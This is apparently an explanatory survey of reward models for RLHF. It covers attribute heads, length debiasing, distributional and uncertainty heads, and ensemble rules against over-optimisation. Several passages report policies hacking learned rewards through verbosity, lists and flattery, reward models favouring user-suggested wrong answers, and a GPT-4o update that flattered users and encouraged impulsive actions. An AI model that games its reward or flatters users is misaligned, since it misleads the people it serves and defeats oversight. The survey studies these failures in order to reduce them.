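ArmoRM learns its attribute scores first and its gate afterwards. *Pragma-VL* compares this staged training with joint training for reward models that judge answers to questions about images. GPT-4o rated each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and assigned each quality a weight for that question. The training target was the weighted score.

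The single-head model learned only this target. The sequential model learned the two qualities first, then froze those heads and trained a small network to combine their scores. The parallel model learned all three outputs together by minimising

(1 − λ) · Bradley-Terry loss on the weighted score + λ · squared error on all three outputs.

These are the accuracies on validation pairs whose labeled scores differed by at least 2 points:

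| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1 |
| Sequential | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Parallel | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

The sequential model judged each quality fairly well but lost accuracy when it combined them. Its second stage inherits the frozen heads' errors, while joint training can adjust the shared features for all three outputs. *Pragma-VL* also gives a theoretical argument that related labels add information and so reduce estimation error.

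A lead of 17 points over a single head is large, but the test favors the parallel design. GPT-4o labeled the validation data the same way as the training data, and the target combines the two ratings that the parallel model learned directly. People's overall preferences may not reduce to two such ratings. The final reward model also had an advantage in policy training, because a tenth of the rejected answers in its training pairs were examples of reward hacking against a single-head model.

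### A head that absorbs a known bias

A second head can also collect something that the developer wants to remove. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model one linear head for quality and another for length, both reading the same hidden state. During reward training the two scores add up to the reward. During reinforcement learning only the quality score counts. For each pair, the loss is the sum of three parts:

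ranking: −log σ( r_Q(preferred) + r_L(preferred) − r_Q(rejected) − r_L(rejected) )

length: |corr( r_Q, length )| − corr( r_L, length )

separation: | w_Q · w_L |

The length term makes the length head's score follow the number of tokens and pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero. Chen and colleagues compute these correlations over each training batch, separately for preferred and rejected responses. The separation term makes the two heads' weight vectors perpendicular. The quality head could meet both requirements without learning anything about quality if its weights, w_Q, were zero, so they normalise the weights to prevent this.

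The method works only if the developer specifies the bias in advance. The ranking loss depends only on the sum of the two scores, so adding any quantity to one head and subtracting it from the other leaves the loss unchanged. Without the length term, nothing would determine which head learned about length. A bias that nobody measured, such as one towards flattery or confident wording, could remain in the quality score.

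Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 22,065 human comparisons. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 with the standard model to 0.01 with the quality head, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head still favored longer answers. It was right 82.4% of the time when people preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The standard model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the quality head picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs and the standard model in about 78%.

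The correlation is near zero even though this preference remains, because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. A reward model can favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt even if longer answers don't score higher across prompts. Fein and colleagues make the same criticism of later corrections for length, and it also applies to ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment.

ODIN still produced better policies. Chen and colleagues ran PPO and a simpler algorithm, ReMax, with many settings and compared policies that wrote answers of similar length. Above about 210 tokens, GPT-4 rated the best policies trained with ODIN higher than the best ones trained with the standard reward model, with or without a length penalty. Eight students compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths and preferred ODIN's policies at all three. This human study is small, but matching the lengths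 makes the comparison fairer.

By 2026, some reward models penalized long answers instead of favoring them. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct one. The oldest model favored wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, scored wordy answers so low that they sometimes ranked a shorter wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

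Their own remedy needs no retraining. They subtract the average hidden state of concise correct answers from that of wordy ones and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from every hidden state:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

With a linear head, removing the direction p is the same as replacing the weight vector w with w − (w · p) p. Removing the length direction lowered the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04 when the reward models chose among 64 answers to the same prompt. It also lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced an unwarranted penalty for phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" and, for some models, a preference for answers in certain positions.

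Removing a direction did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, they ranked a wrong answer suggested by the user above the correct one 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for this bias also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. A developer may therefore identify a bias correctly and still be unable to separate it from useful information.

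### Predicting a distribution

Attribute heads separate qualities, but each quality still gets one number. A distributional head instead predicts how widely people's judgements of a response vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues train such heads on ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and sets

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

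where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The other version gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced score levels. The predicted preference for A is then the total probability of the combinations in which A's level is higher, with ties counting as half. In the opening example, this second version can match every win rate. It puts the mediocre response entirely at 0 and the divisive one half at 2 and half at −2.

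Both versions treat the values of the two responses as independent, which is wrong when the same people like both. Say one response is worth 2 to the first group and −1 to the second, and the other is worth 1 and −2. Everyone prefers the first response, but a model with the correct distribution for each response would predict that it wins only 75% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used distributional heads to detect that the HH-RLHF labels mixed two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the share of the total variance in value that comes from differences between responses rather than from the predicted spread within each one. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together.

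The predicted spread is useful only if the developer uses it when scoring responses. When responses were ranked by mean score, the distributional models put the harmful answer to a jailbreak first 31% to 32% of the time, compared with 25% for the standard model. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution lowered this to 20% for the mean-and-variance version and 13% for the score-level version. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 points for the mean-and-variance version and stayed the same for the score-level version. The researchers did not train a policy on these scores.

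When ratings are available, a head can learn their distribution directly. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, uses ArmoRM's 19 attributes and predicts 19 quantiles for each, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. For a rating R and a predicted quantile q at level τ, the loss is

τ · (R − q) if R is at least q, and (1 − τ) · (q − R) if R is lower.

At τ = 0.05, the loss for guessing too high is 19 times the loss for guessing too low by the same amount. The average loss is therefore lowest when 5% of the ratings lie below q.

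A gate then averages the attributes' quantiles level by level. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles can hide conflicts between attributes that a mixture would show. If helpfulness is certain to be 1 and safety certain to be 0, equal weights put every quantile at 0.5, as if the response were mediocre in both respects, whereas a true mixture would put half the probability at 0 and half at 1.

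The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench's four main categories, against 90.8 for ArmoRM. With about 3,000 test pairs, chance could easily produce such a gap. Dorka expects the main benefit to come in policy training, where the developer can replace the average reward with

E[ −exp( −λ · r ) ].

This penalises low outcomes more than it rewards high ones. With λ = 1, the divisive response from the opening example gets −3.76 and the mediocre one −1. A policy trained this way scored higher in the bottom quarter of the distribution and about the same on average. However, the improvement was measured with the same reward model, so it is uncertain whether people would notice fewer bad answers.

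*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies score levels to image generation, with nine levels from 1 to 5. A 27-billion-parameter model reasons about an image before predicting the distribution, and a 9-billion-parameter model learns to predict the same distribution without the reasoning. On the team's own test set, the larger model agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time and the smaller one 88.6%. People also preferred images from a generator trained on the smaller model's scores to those from the original generator, by a net 41 percentage points. The benefit comes from finer and better-supervised scores. The reward is still the average of the distribution, so it doesn't reflect how much people disagree and treats a divisive image like a mediocre one.

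### Disagreement is not the same as ignorance

A wide distribution can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains however much data is collected, such as disagreement between people. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and more data of the right kind reduces it. If a thousand people rate a response and split evenly between 1 and 5, the aleatoric uncertainty is large but the average is known quite precisely. For a response in a language that the training data barely covers, the predicted reward may be far off even if all speakers of that language would give it the same rating.

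*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of measuring epistemic uncertainty, represents this uncertainty by an upper and a lower bound on each reward. If A's reward lies between 0.5 and 2.5 and B's between 0 and 1, the probability that a labeler prefers A lies between σ(0.5 − 1) = 38% and σ(2.5 − 0) = 92%. The midpoints alone would give 73%. More relevant data should bring these bounds closer together but should not change a correctly predicted spread of opinion.

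A variance head learns only the spread of opinion. For a rating R, the standard likelihood loss is, apart from a constant,

log σ + (R − μ)² / (2σ²).

For any one kind of response, this loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared distance between the ratings and the predicted mean. Training pushes σ² toward that value only for responses like those in the training data. On unfamiliar text, the model extrapolates both μ and σ from the hidden state, so σ can be small even when μ is badly wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method does not model uncertainty from limited data, and Dorka also restricts the quantile model to aleatoric uncertainty.

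The choice of loss can even remove the spread altogether. Lou and colleagues predicted a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes and tried two ways of training them. One was the likelihood loss. The other drew a random score from the predicted distribution and penalised its squared distance from the rating, which on average equals

(μ − R)² + σ².

This is lowest at σ = 0 whatever the ratings are, and in practice σ shrank to about 0.01. Yet this version scored highest on RewardBench. The table compares the heads after training on the same ratings, from two starting models:

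| Head | From a Skywork reward model | From ArmoRM's starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Original single score | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Attribute scores, no variance | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Mean and variance, likelihood loss | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Mean and variance, sampled scores | 92.9 | 89.9 |

The likelihood version, whose variance is meaningful, did slightly worse than plain attribute scores. The sampled version's lead is also hard to interpret because Lou and colleagues averaged the weights of two training runs for it but used a single run for the likelihood version. A high benchmark score is therefore not evidence that a head's variance is informative.

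Some evidence suggests that a variance head can detect unfamiliar text. Lou and colleagues used multiplication problems as an example of such text, and the model trained with the likelihood loss predicted much larger variances for them than for ordinary conversations. But multiplication is only one kind of unfamiliar input, and it differs obviously from conversation. Text that a policy learns to write under optimisation pressure may look far more like the training data.

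Filtering by variance also helped to train policies. When Lou and colleagues ran repeated rounds of DPO on all the pairs their reward model labeled, the policy got worse. Keeping only the half with the lowest variance produced a better policy than using a matched reward model. With PPO, the policy beat its starting model 60.2% of the time according to GPT-4, and penalising high-variance responses raised this win rate at all three thresholds they tried. These gains could come from avoiding contested answers, unfamiliar ones or both. To measure epistemic uncertainty more directly, they trained three of these models with different random seeds and used the largest gap between their scores.

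## Combining several reward models into one score

To build an ensemble, a developer trains several reward models, called members, and combines their scores into one. If the members make different errors, combining their scores cancels some of the error. Members that differ only in their random seed usually give similar scores to responses like those in their training data and more varied scores to unfamiliar ones. A wide spread of scores is a warning that at least one member is wrong.

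Combining reward models is as old as their modern use. In their 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained three networks at a time, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. They rescaled each network's output and used the average as the reward. To choose which pairs to send to labelers, they collected ten times as many candidates as they needed and picked those on which the three predictions varied most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They also tried training without an ensemble, but that version chose its pairs at random too, so the results don't isolate the effect of averaging.

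Researchers still use ensembles to choose comparisons, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) first used ensembles against over-optimisation in language models.

### Five ways to combine scores

Let r₁ to r_k be the scores that k members give to one response. The common rules are

mean: μ = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

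median: the middle score

minimum: the lowest score

mean minus weighted variance: μ − λ·s², where s² = Σ (rᵢ − μ)² / k

mean minus standard deviation: μ − s

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum, the median and the standard-deviation penalty in *Helping or Herding?* (2023).

Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0, and response B scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 8.8. The first four models score A about a point higher than B. The fifth model's score of 8.8 for B is probably an error.

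| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.6 | B |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.1 | A |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.9 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.0 | −2.2 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.9 | −0.5 | A |

When the scores of five members are averaged, a large error in one can outweigh the other four. Text that raises any one member's score by five points raises the mean by a full point, and optimisation is good at finding such text. The policy would have to inflate the scores of three members to raise the median without limit, and of all five to raise the minimum without limit.

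The variance penalty works differently. Raising member i's score slightly changes the combined score by

(1/k) · [ 1 − 2λ(rᵢ − μ) ]

times that amount. This is negative once the member's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. With λ = 0.5, the policy therefore loses reward if it pushes one member's score further once that score is more than a point above the average.

Penalizing variance can rank one response below another even when every member rates it at least as highly. For example, if five members give one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 8.8 and give another 2 each, the mean minus half the variance is −0.3 for the first and 2 for the second. The standard-deviation penalty has the same flaw in a milder form, giving the first response 0.6.

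Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a value of λ that suits one set of reward models may be far too large or too small for another. The mean is also sensitive to scale when the members have different designs. For example, ArmoRM's scores are so much closer together than the older Skywork model's that a plain average of the two would rank responses almost exactly as the Skywork model does. Rescaling each member's scores before averaging, as in the 2017 work, avoids this.

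### One formula behind three of the rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty turn out to be versions of a single formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They imagine an adversary who chooses how much weight each member gets. The adversary wants the weighted average to be as low as possible but pays β for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting score is

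−β · log( average of exp(−rᵢ/β) ).

The adversary multiplies each member's weight by exp(−rᵢ/β), just as the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). If β is very large, the penalty keeps the weights almost unchanged and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

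In the example, this formula gives B a score of 2.2 at β = 10, 1.3 at β = 1 and 1.0 at β = 0.1, while A's score stays at about 2.0, so B still wins when β is large. At β = 1, the matching variance penalty has λ = 0.5 and gives B a score of −2.2. No weighting of the five members could produce this score, because the lowest of B's scores is 0.9. The penalty produces it because B's scores are far from normally distributed.

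Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default, because five ensemble members are too few to estimate the finer shape of the score distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% when scores are normally distributed.

Hahami and colleagues also propose using the KL penalty from policy training as β, which would remove the need to tune λ. This doesn't match practice very well. Coste and colleagues had good results with a KL penalty of 0.01 and λ = 0.5, whereas the formula would give λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues allow the two values of β to differ, and suggest that a tuned λ may be making up for members whose disagreement is a poor measure of their error. They derive the formula but don't test it in training, so for now it is more useful for understanding the rules than for choosing λ.

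Uncertainty alone does not justify lowering a score. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment gives a combined score of β · log(average of exp(rᵢ/β)), which is higher when members disagree and equals 7.2 for B at β = 1. The reason to lower the score is that training will push the policy toward responses the members overrate.

### Why members' scores may not be comparable

Taking the minimum means comparing scores from different members, but training on comparisons doesn't ensure that those scores share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so each member can end up with a different constant added to all its scores for that prompt.

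In the example, subtracting 5 from both of the fifth member's scores gives −3.0 for A and 3.8 for B, which leaves its preference between them unchanged. The minimum across members is now −3.0 for A and 0.9 for B, so the minimum rule switches to B. Both penalties also switch to B, because A's scores are now more spread out than B's. The median still chooses A, but larger shifts can change that too. Adding 20 to the first two members' scores and subtracting 20 from the next two members' scores makes the fifth member's score the median for both responses, so B wins.

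Taking the mean avoids this problem because the shifts add the same amount to every response to a prompt. This changes neither the response that best-of-n selects nor the exact optimum of KL-penalised training.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants by adding a small penalty to the loss:

−log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ ) + η · ( r⁺ + r⁻ )²,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Shifting both scores by c leaves the first term alone and changes the sum in the second by 2c, so the loss is lowest when the two scores add up to zero. Even a tiny η is enough to settle the constant. A large one would do harm when a prompt has several overlapping pairs. If labelers compare three responses in every combination, all three pairs can add up to zero only if every score is zero, so the penalty would shrink the gaps that the model is supposed to learn.

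After centring, each member scores a response relative to roughly the same baseline, the typical training response to that prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* adds a similar term so that the variance between its score heads reflects uncertainty instead of arbitrary offsets.

The baseline is still a convention, however, and the results of the cautious rules depend on it. If A and B were themselves the training pair, centring would give A scores of 0.5, 0.35, 0.6, 0.45 and −3.4, and B the same numbers with the signs reversed. The minimum would then be −3.4 for A and −0.6 for B, so the minimum rule would choose B. Of the five rules, only the median would still choose A. The fifth member has learned only that B is much better than A. Comparisons between the two cannot show whether it overrates B or underrates A, because that depends on the baseline.

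The log-ratio in an implicit reward model leaves out β · log Z(x), which is constant for a given prompt but differs between ensemble members. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts each member's average reward on other responses to the same prompt, taken from data that the member did not train on, and then takes the minimum over the ensemble.

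### Testing cautious rules against a gold model

Coste and colleagues compared the rules using a gold reward model, with 7 billion parameters and trained on human preferences, in place of human labelers. The policy, Pythia-1.4B fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations, wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the pairs. In a second version of the dataset, they flipped 25% of the labels at random because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

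The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble normally had five members. Members of an ensemble were trained with the same data and settings, and differed only in the random starting weights of the score head and the order of the training data.

With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average result of using a single member. At n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4, the final gold score was about 30% higher without label noise and about 75% higher with it. With noisy labels, the gold score under the mean eventually fell, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation.

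Percentage improvements in reward are hard to interpret because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Win rates are clearer, and they make the gain look smaller. The 75% improvement corresponds to beating a single member's choice in about 58% of comparisons scored by the gold model. The table shows percentage win rates against single reward models, with noisy labels.

| Size of each member | Optimisation | Mean | Mean minus half the variance |
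|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 44 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

For best-of-n, plain averaging provides most of the benefit. Under PPO, the variance penalty adds 7 or 8 points, and with the smallest members, averaging is hardly better than using a single model. This is probably because PPO can steer the policy towards text that one member scores too highly, while best-of-n can only choose among responses the original policy generates.

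The change in disagreement during PPO supports this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1.

Under PPO, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. This penalty caused no notable loss of gold reward, and a run extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps stayed stable. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then gained much less. This is the main practical argument for an ensemble. A cautious ensemble restrains the policy mostly where its members disagree, rather than everywhere, as a strong KL penalty does.

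A developer could not have matched the ensembles by picking the single member with the lowest validation loss. Among the 44-million-parameter proxies, the one with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. Ensembles of four worked about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three were noticeably worse. The ensembles also kept their advantage with larger proxies, more training data and 35% label noise.

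These were small models, even for 2023, and the label noise was easier for an ensemble to handle than real human error, because random flips are unrelated to what a response contains, whereas people make consistent mistakes that every member can learn. Higher gold scores also did not make the answers accurate. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with a single reward model repeatedly said that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided the repetition but placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

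Eisenstein and colleagues, whose results were less favorable to ensembles overall, used human-labeled preference data and ensembles of five T5 models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The differences between combination rules were small. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and they judged the minimum worse than the alternatives overall. The minimum and the standard-deviation penalty did slightly better only with smaller models on one summarisation task.

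### The price of caution

A cautious rule lowers a response's score when the members' scores differ, whether some members overrate the response or some underrate a good one. Scores tend to differ on anything rare in the members' training data, including exploits, original arguments, unusual formats and less common languages. Good but unusual responses therefore lose points along with bad ones.

If the members' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the minimum of five scores is on average 1.16·s below the mean. Suppose all five members give a conventional answer 2.0, while their scores for an original answer have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The minimum for the original answer will be about 1.6, so the conventional answer wins despite its lower mean score. With ten members the expected penalty rises to 1.54·s, so adding members makes the minimum more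 conservative even if the new members are no less accurate than the old ones.

With the minimum, one member's low score can also decide the result, however high the other scores are. If four members score a response at 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6 and the fifth gives it 1.8, it loses to response A from the earlier example, whose lowest score is 1.9. Using the mean minus half the variance, the same response scores 2.8 and easily beats response A.

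On this evidence, the mean is a sensible default for best-of-n and for training with a strong KL penalty. A mild variance penalty seems worth trying in longer reinforcement-learning runs. The minimum is harder to recommend because it discards all but the lowest score and depends heavily on how the developer sets the baseline.

### How developers combine rewards in practice

Lambert writes that best practices for training reward models are not strongly established, and the same is true of combining them. *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes something close to a classic ensemble, with four reward models trained from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same 700,000 preference pairs. The developers varied the learning rate, its schedule and the number of passes over the data, then averaged the four networks' weights into a single reward model that needs no more computation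 to run than one member. Running the members separately takes more computation and memory. The ten full copies of a 2-billion-parameter model considered in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) would take up about 90 gigabytes.

Most combinations in recent technical reports join different kinds of signal instead of copies of one model. Disagreement among copies is a sign of error because they all estimate the same quantity, but a signal that measures correctness and one that measures tone will often disagree even if both are right. The weights in such a combination reflect how much the developer cares about each signal.

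*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists three kinds of reward for general chat training. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can check. Scalar reward models give consistent scores and take little compute, but policies exploit them more easily. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, according to the report, but their scores vary more. This advantage is limited, since Raychev and colleagues saw policies lose much of their progress when trained with generative judges. The GLM-5 developers use all three kinds to balance their weaknesses but don't report the weights.

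*CogEvol* (2026), which trains a model to create teaching materials, gives an exact formula for slides:

reward = 0.6 · judge score + 0.4 · rule score.

Both scores run from 0 to 5. The judge is a vision-language model, and the rules check for faults such as overlapping elements and tables that run off the slide. In a weighted sum like this, a high score on one part can make up for a failure on the other. A slide with 5 from the judge and 1 from the rules gets 3.4, while a slide with 3 from the judge and 3.5 from the rules gets 3.2.

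The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises against weighted sums that let a learned score make up for a failed test. It recommends using the test result to gate, filter or calibrate the learned score. With a gate, code that fails its tests gets no reward, and the learned score only ranks the code that passes. *CogEvol* also uses a gate in its reward for interactive web pages.

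*AgentOmnia* (2026) chooses the type of reward for each task. A router sends each of the policy's attempts to a rule-based check, to a judge with written grading criteria, or to both. The check and the judge each return 0 or 1. If the rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the attempt instead.

Different kinds of signals can complement one another. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used the same Qwen3.5 judge to score responses for overall quality and against criteria written for each prompt. On RewardBench 2, the first method reached 80.0 and the second 77.0. Combining them reached 84.7, and adding checks by code raised this to 85.1.

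A bad component can also ruin a combination. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics using three basic reward functions plus others found by an automated search. The basic three alone gave an F1 score of 0.609, and the best larger set gave 0.795. One randomly drawn set included a function that had given only 0.059 on its own, and training with that set gave 0.047, even though it also contained the three basic rewards.

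Adding a useful reward signal can still do harm by changing the balance among the signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on many reward signals, and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good and test users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

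## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

Combining scores removes only the errors on which members differ. If every member overrates long answers, the mean, median and minimum of their scores are also too high for those answers, and a penalty for disagreement does not correct this because the members agree. An ensemble is therefore more useful when its members share fewer errors.

Many reward functions fit the same preference pairs about equally well and rank familiar responses in nearly the same order, but score unfamiliar text differently. The random seed helps determine which of these functions training produces. Researchers call this underspecification, and an ensemble of copies trained with different seeds is useful only because of it.

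### Twenty-five reward models from five pretraining runs

To find out where the differences come from, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text the model read. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for every size and task. A finetune ensemble consists of five models from one pretraining run, and a pretrain ensemble takes one model from each run.

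Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing helpful replies in a dialogue, used human comparisons. The third task was writing news summaries consistent with the article. Its reward models learned from labels for whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points for every size and task. Their scores diverged when one of the models selected the responses. The 3-billion-parameter models gave an ordinary Reddit summary an average score of 0.67. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its pick an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave those picks 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. The gain in score was therefore only 76% as large when measured by models from other runs, compared with 89% for models from the same run.

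These shares are nearly the same for the best of two, so the disagreement grew only in proportion to the gain, as it would if each model added its own random noise. Even so, two models from different runs chose the same summary out of 64 just 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run. Reinforcement learning had a stronger effect, lowering the rank correlation between the models' scores during training, most of all with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs.

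### What different pretraining seeds add

The main evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it scored the selected response above one from the starting policy. The ensembles in the table averaged their members' scores.

| Task | Size of each member | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
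| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpful replies, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpful replies, best of 32 | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpful replies, best of 32 | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

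Pretrain ensembles had the best results in every comparison. On summaries, however, a larger single model often did as well or better. One 770-million-parameter model beat five 220-million-parameter models by 7 points, and one 3-billion-parameter model matched five 770-million-parameter models. On helpful replies, the five 770-million-parameter models did slightly better than the single 3-billion-parameter model. A developer with the resources for five pretraining runs should therefore also consider one larger run.

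The benefit was greater in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The next table shows the evaluator's average reward for helpful replies when each ensemble member had 220 million parameters.

| Reward used for training | KL penalty 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

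All three over-optimised, but the pretrain ensemble did so later and lost much less. With 3-billion-parameter members, the reward was still rising under both kinds of ensemble at the weakest penalty tested, 0.01, but had begun to fall under a single model.

An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members may share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated the results for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a large Google model that was not trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still beat single models in this evaluation. For best-of-n, pretrain ensembles had a statistically significant advantage over finetune ensembles on summaries but not on helpful replies. PaLM 2 also detected more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluator did. On the factuality task, neither kind of ensemble helped much, probably because every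 member rewarded writing very little.

### Failures that ensembling did not stop

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviors that the policies had learned during reinforcement learning. They compared policies trained using a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models with policies trained using its individual members.

- On helpful replies, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
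- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and a measure of copying from the post doubled too. People had preferred slightly longer summaries that copied slightly more, but nothing close to what the policy ended up writing.
- News summaries trained for factuality became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that states less has less to get wrong.

The counts show a large departure from the training data, but they do not alone show that readers would like the results less, since a list is sometimes the best format. PaLM 2's falling win rates, however, suggest that at least part of the change was harmful. The labels also do not easily explain the frequent use of lists, which were equally common in preferred and rejected responses. Perhaps the ensemble members had learned to reward some quality that lists tend to have, or perhaps the preference came from pretraining. Value biases inherited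 from a common backbone would produce the same kind of shared error.

These failures have persisted as models have grown larger. In a 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues still list verbosity, flattery and formatting tricks as typical of policies trained on learned rewards.

### Why members agree far from their training data

Reward models with the same architecture and training data tend to extrapolate in the same direction on text unlike their training pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles give useful uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where optimisation takes the policy.

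A small example shows how this defeats even the cautious rules. Let x be the extra length of a response, and suppose that five members have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per unit of length. At x = 20 their scores range from 16 to 24, a wider spread than at x = 1. But the minimum is 16, the median is 20 and the mean minus the standard deviation is 17.2, and all of these keep rising with length. The mean minus half the variance is x − 0.01x², which peaks only at x = 50. If readers stop benefiting at x = 2, every rule pushes the policy far past that point, because the members differ in how much they reward extra length but all wrongly continue to reward it.

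An earlier paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), had already found that disagreement between members is a poor guide to error. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned each ensemble from a single pretrained model, which had 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters depending on the experiment. The members differed in the random initial weights of the score head and in which comparisons they were trained on. The task was again to judge Reddit summaries. Gleave and Irving first used the 417-million-parameter ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for labeling, each from 16 random candidates. Choosing the comparisons on which members disagreed most gave no better reward model than choosing at random.

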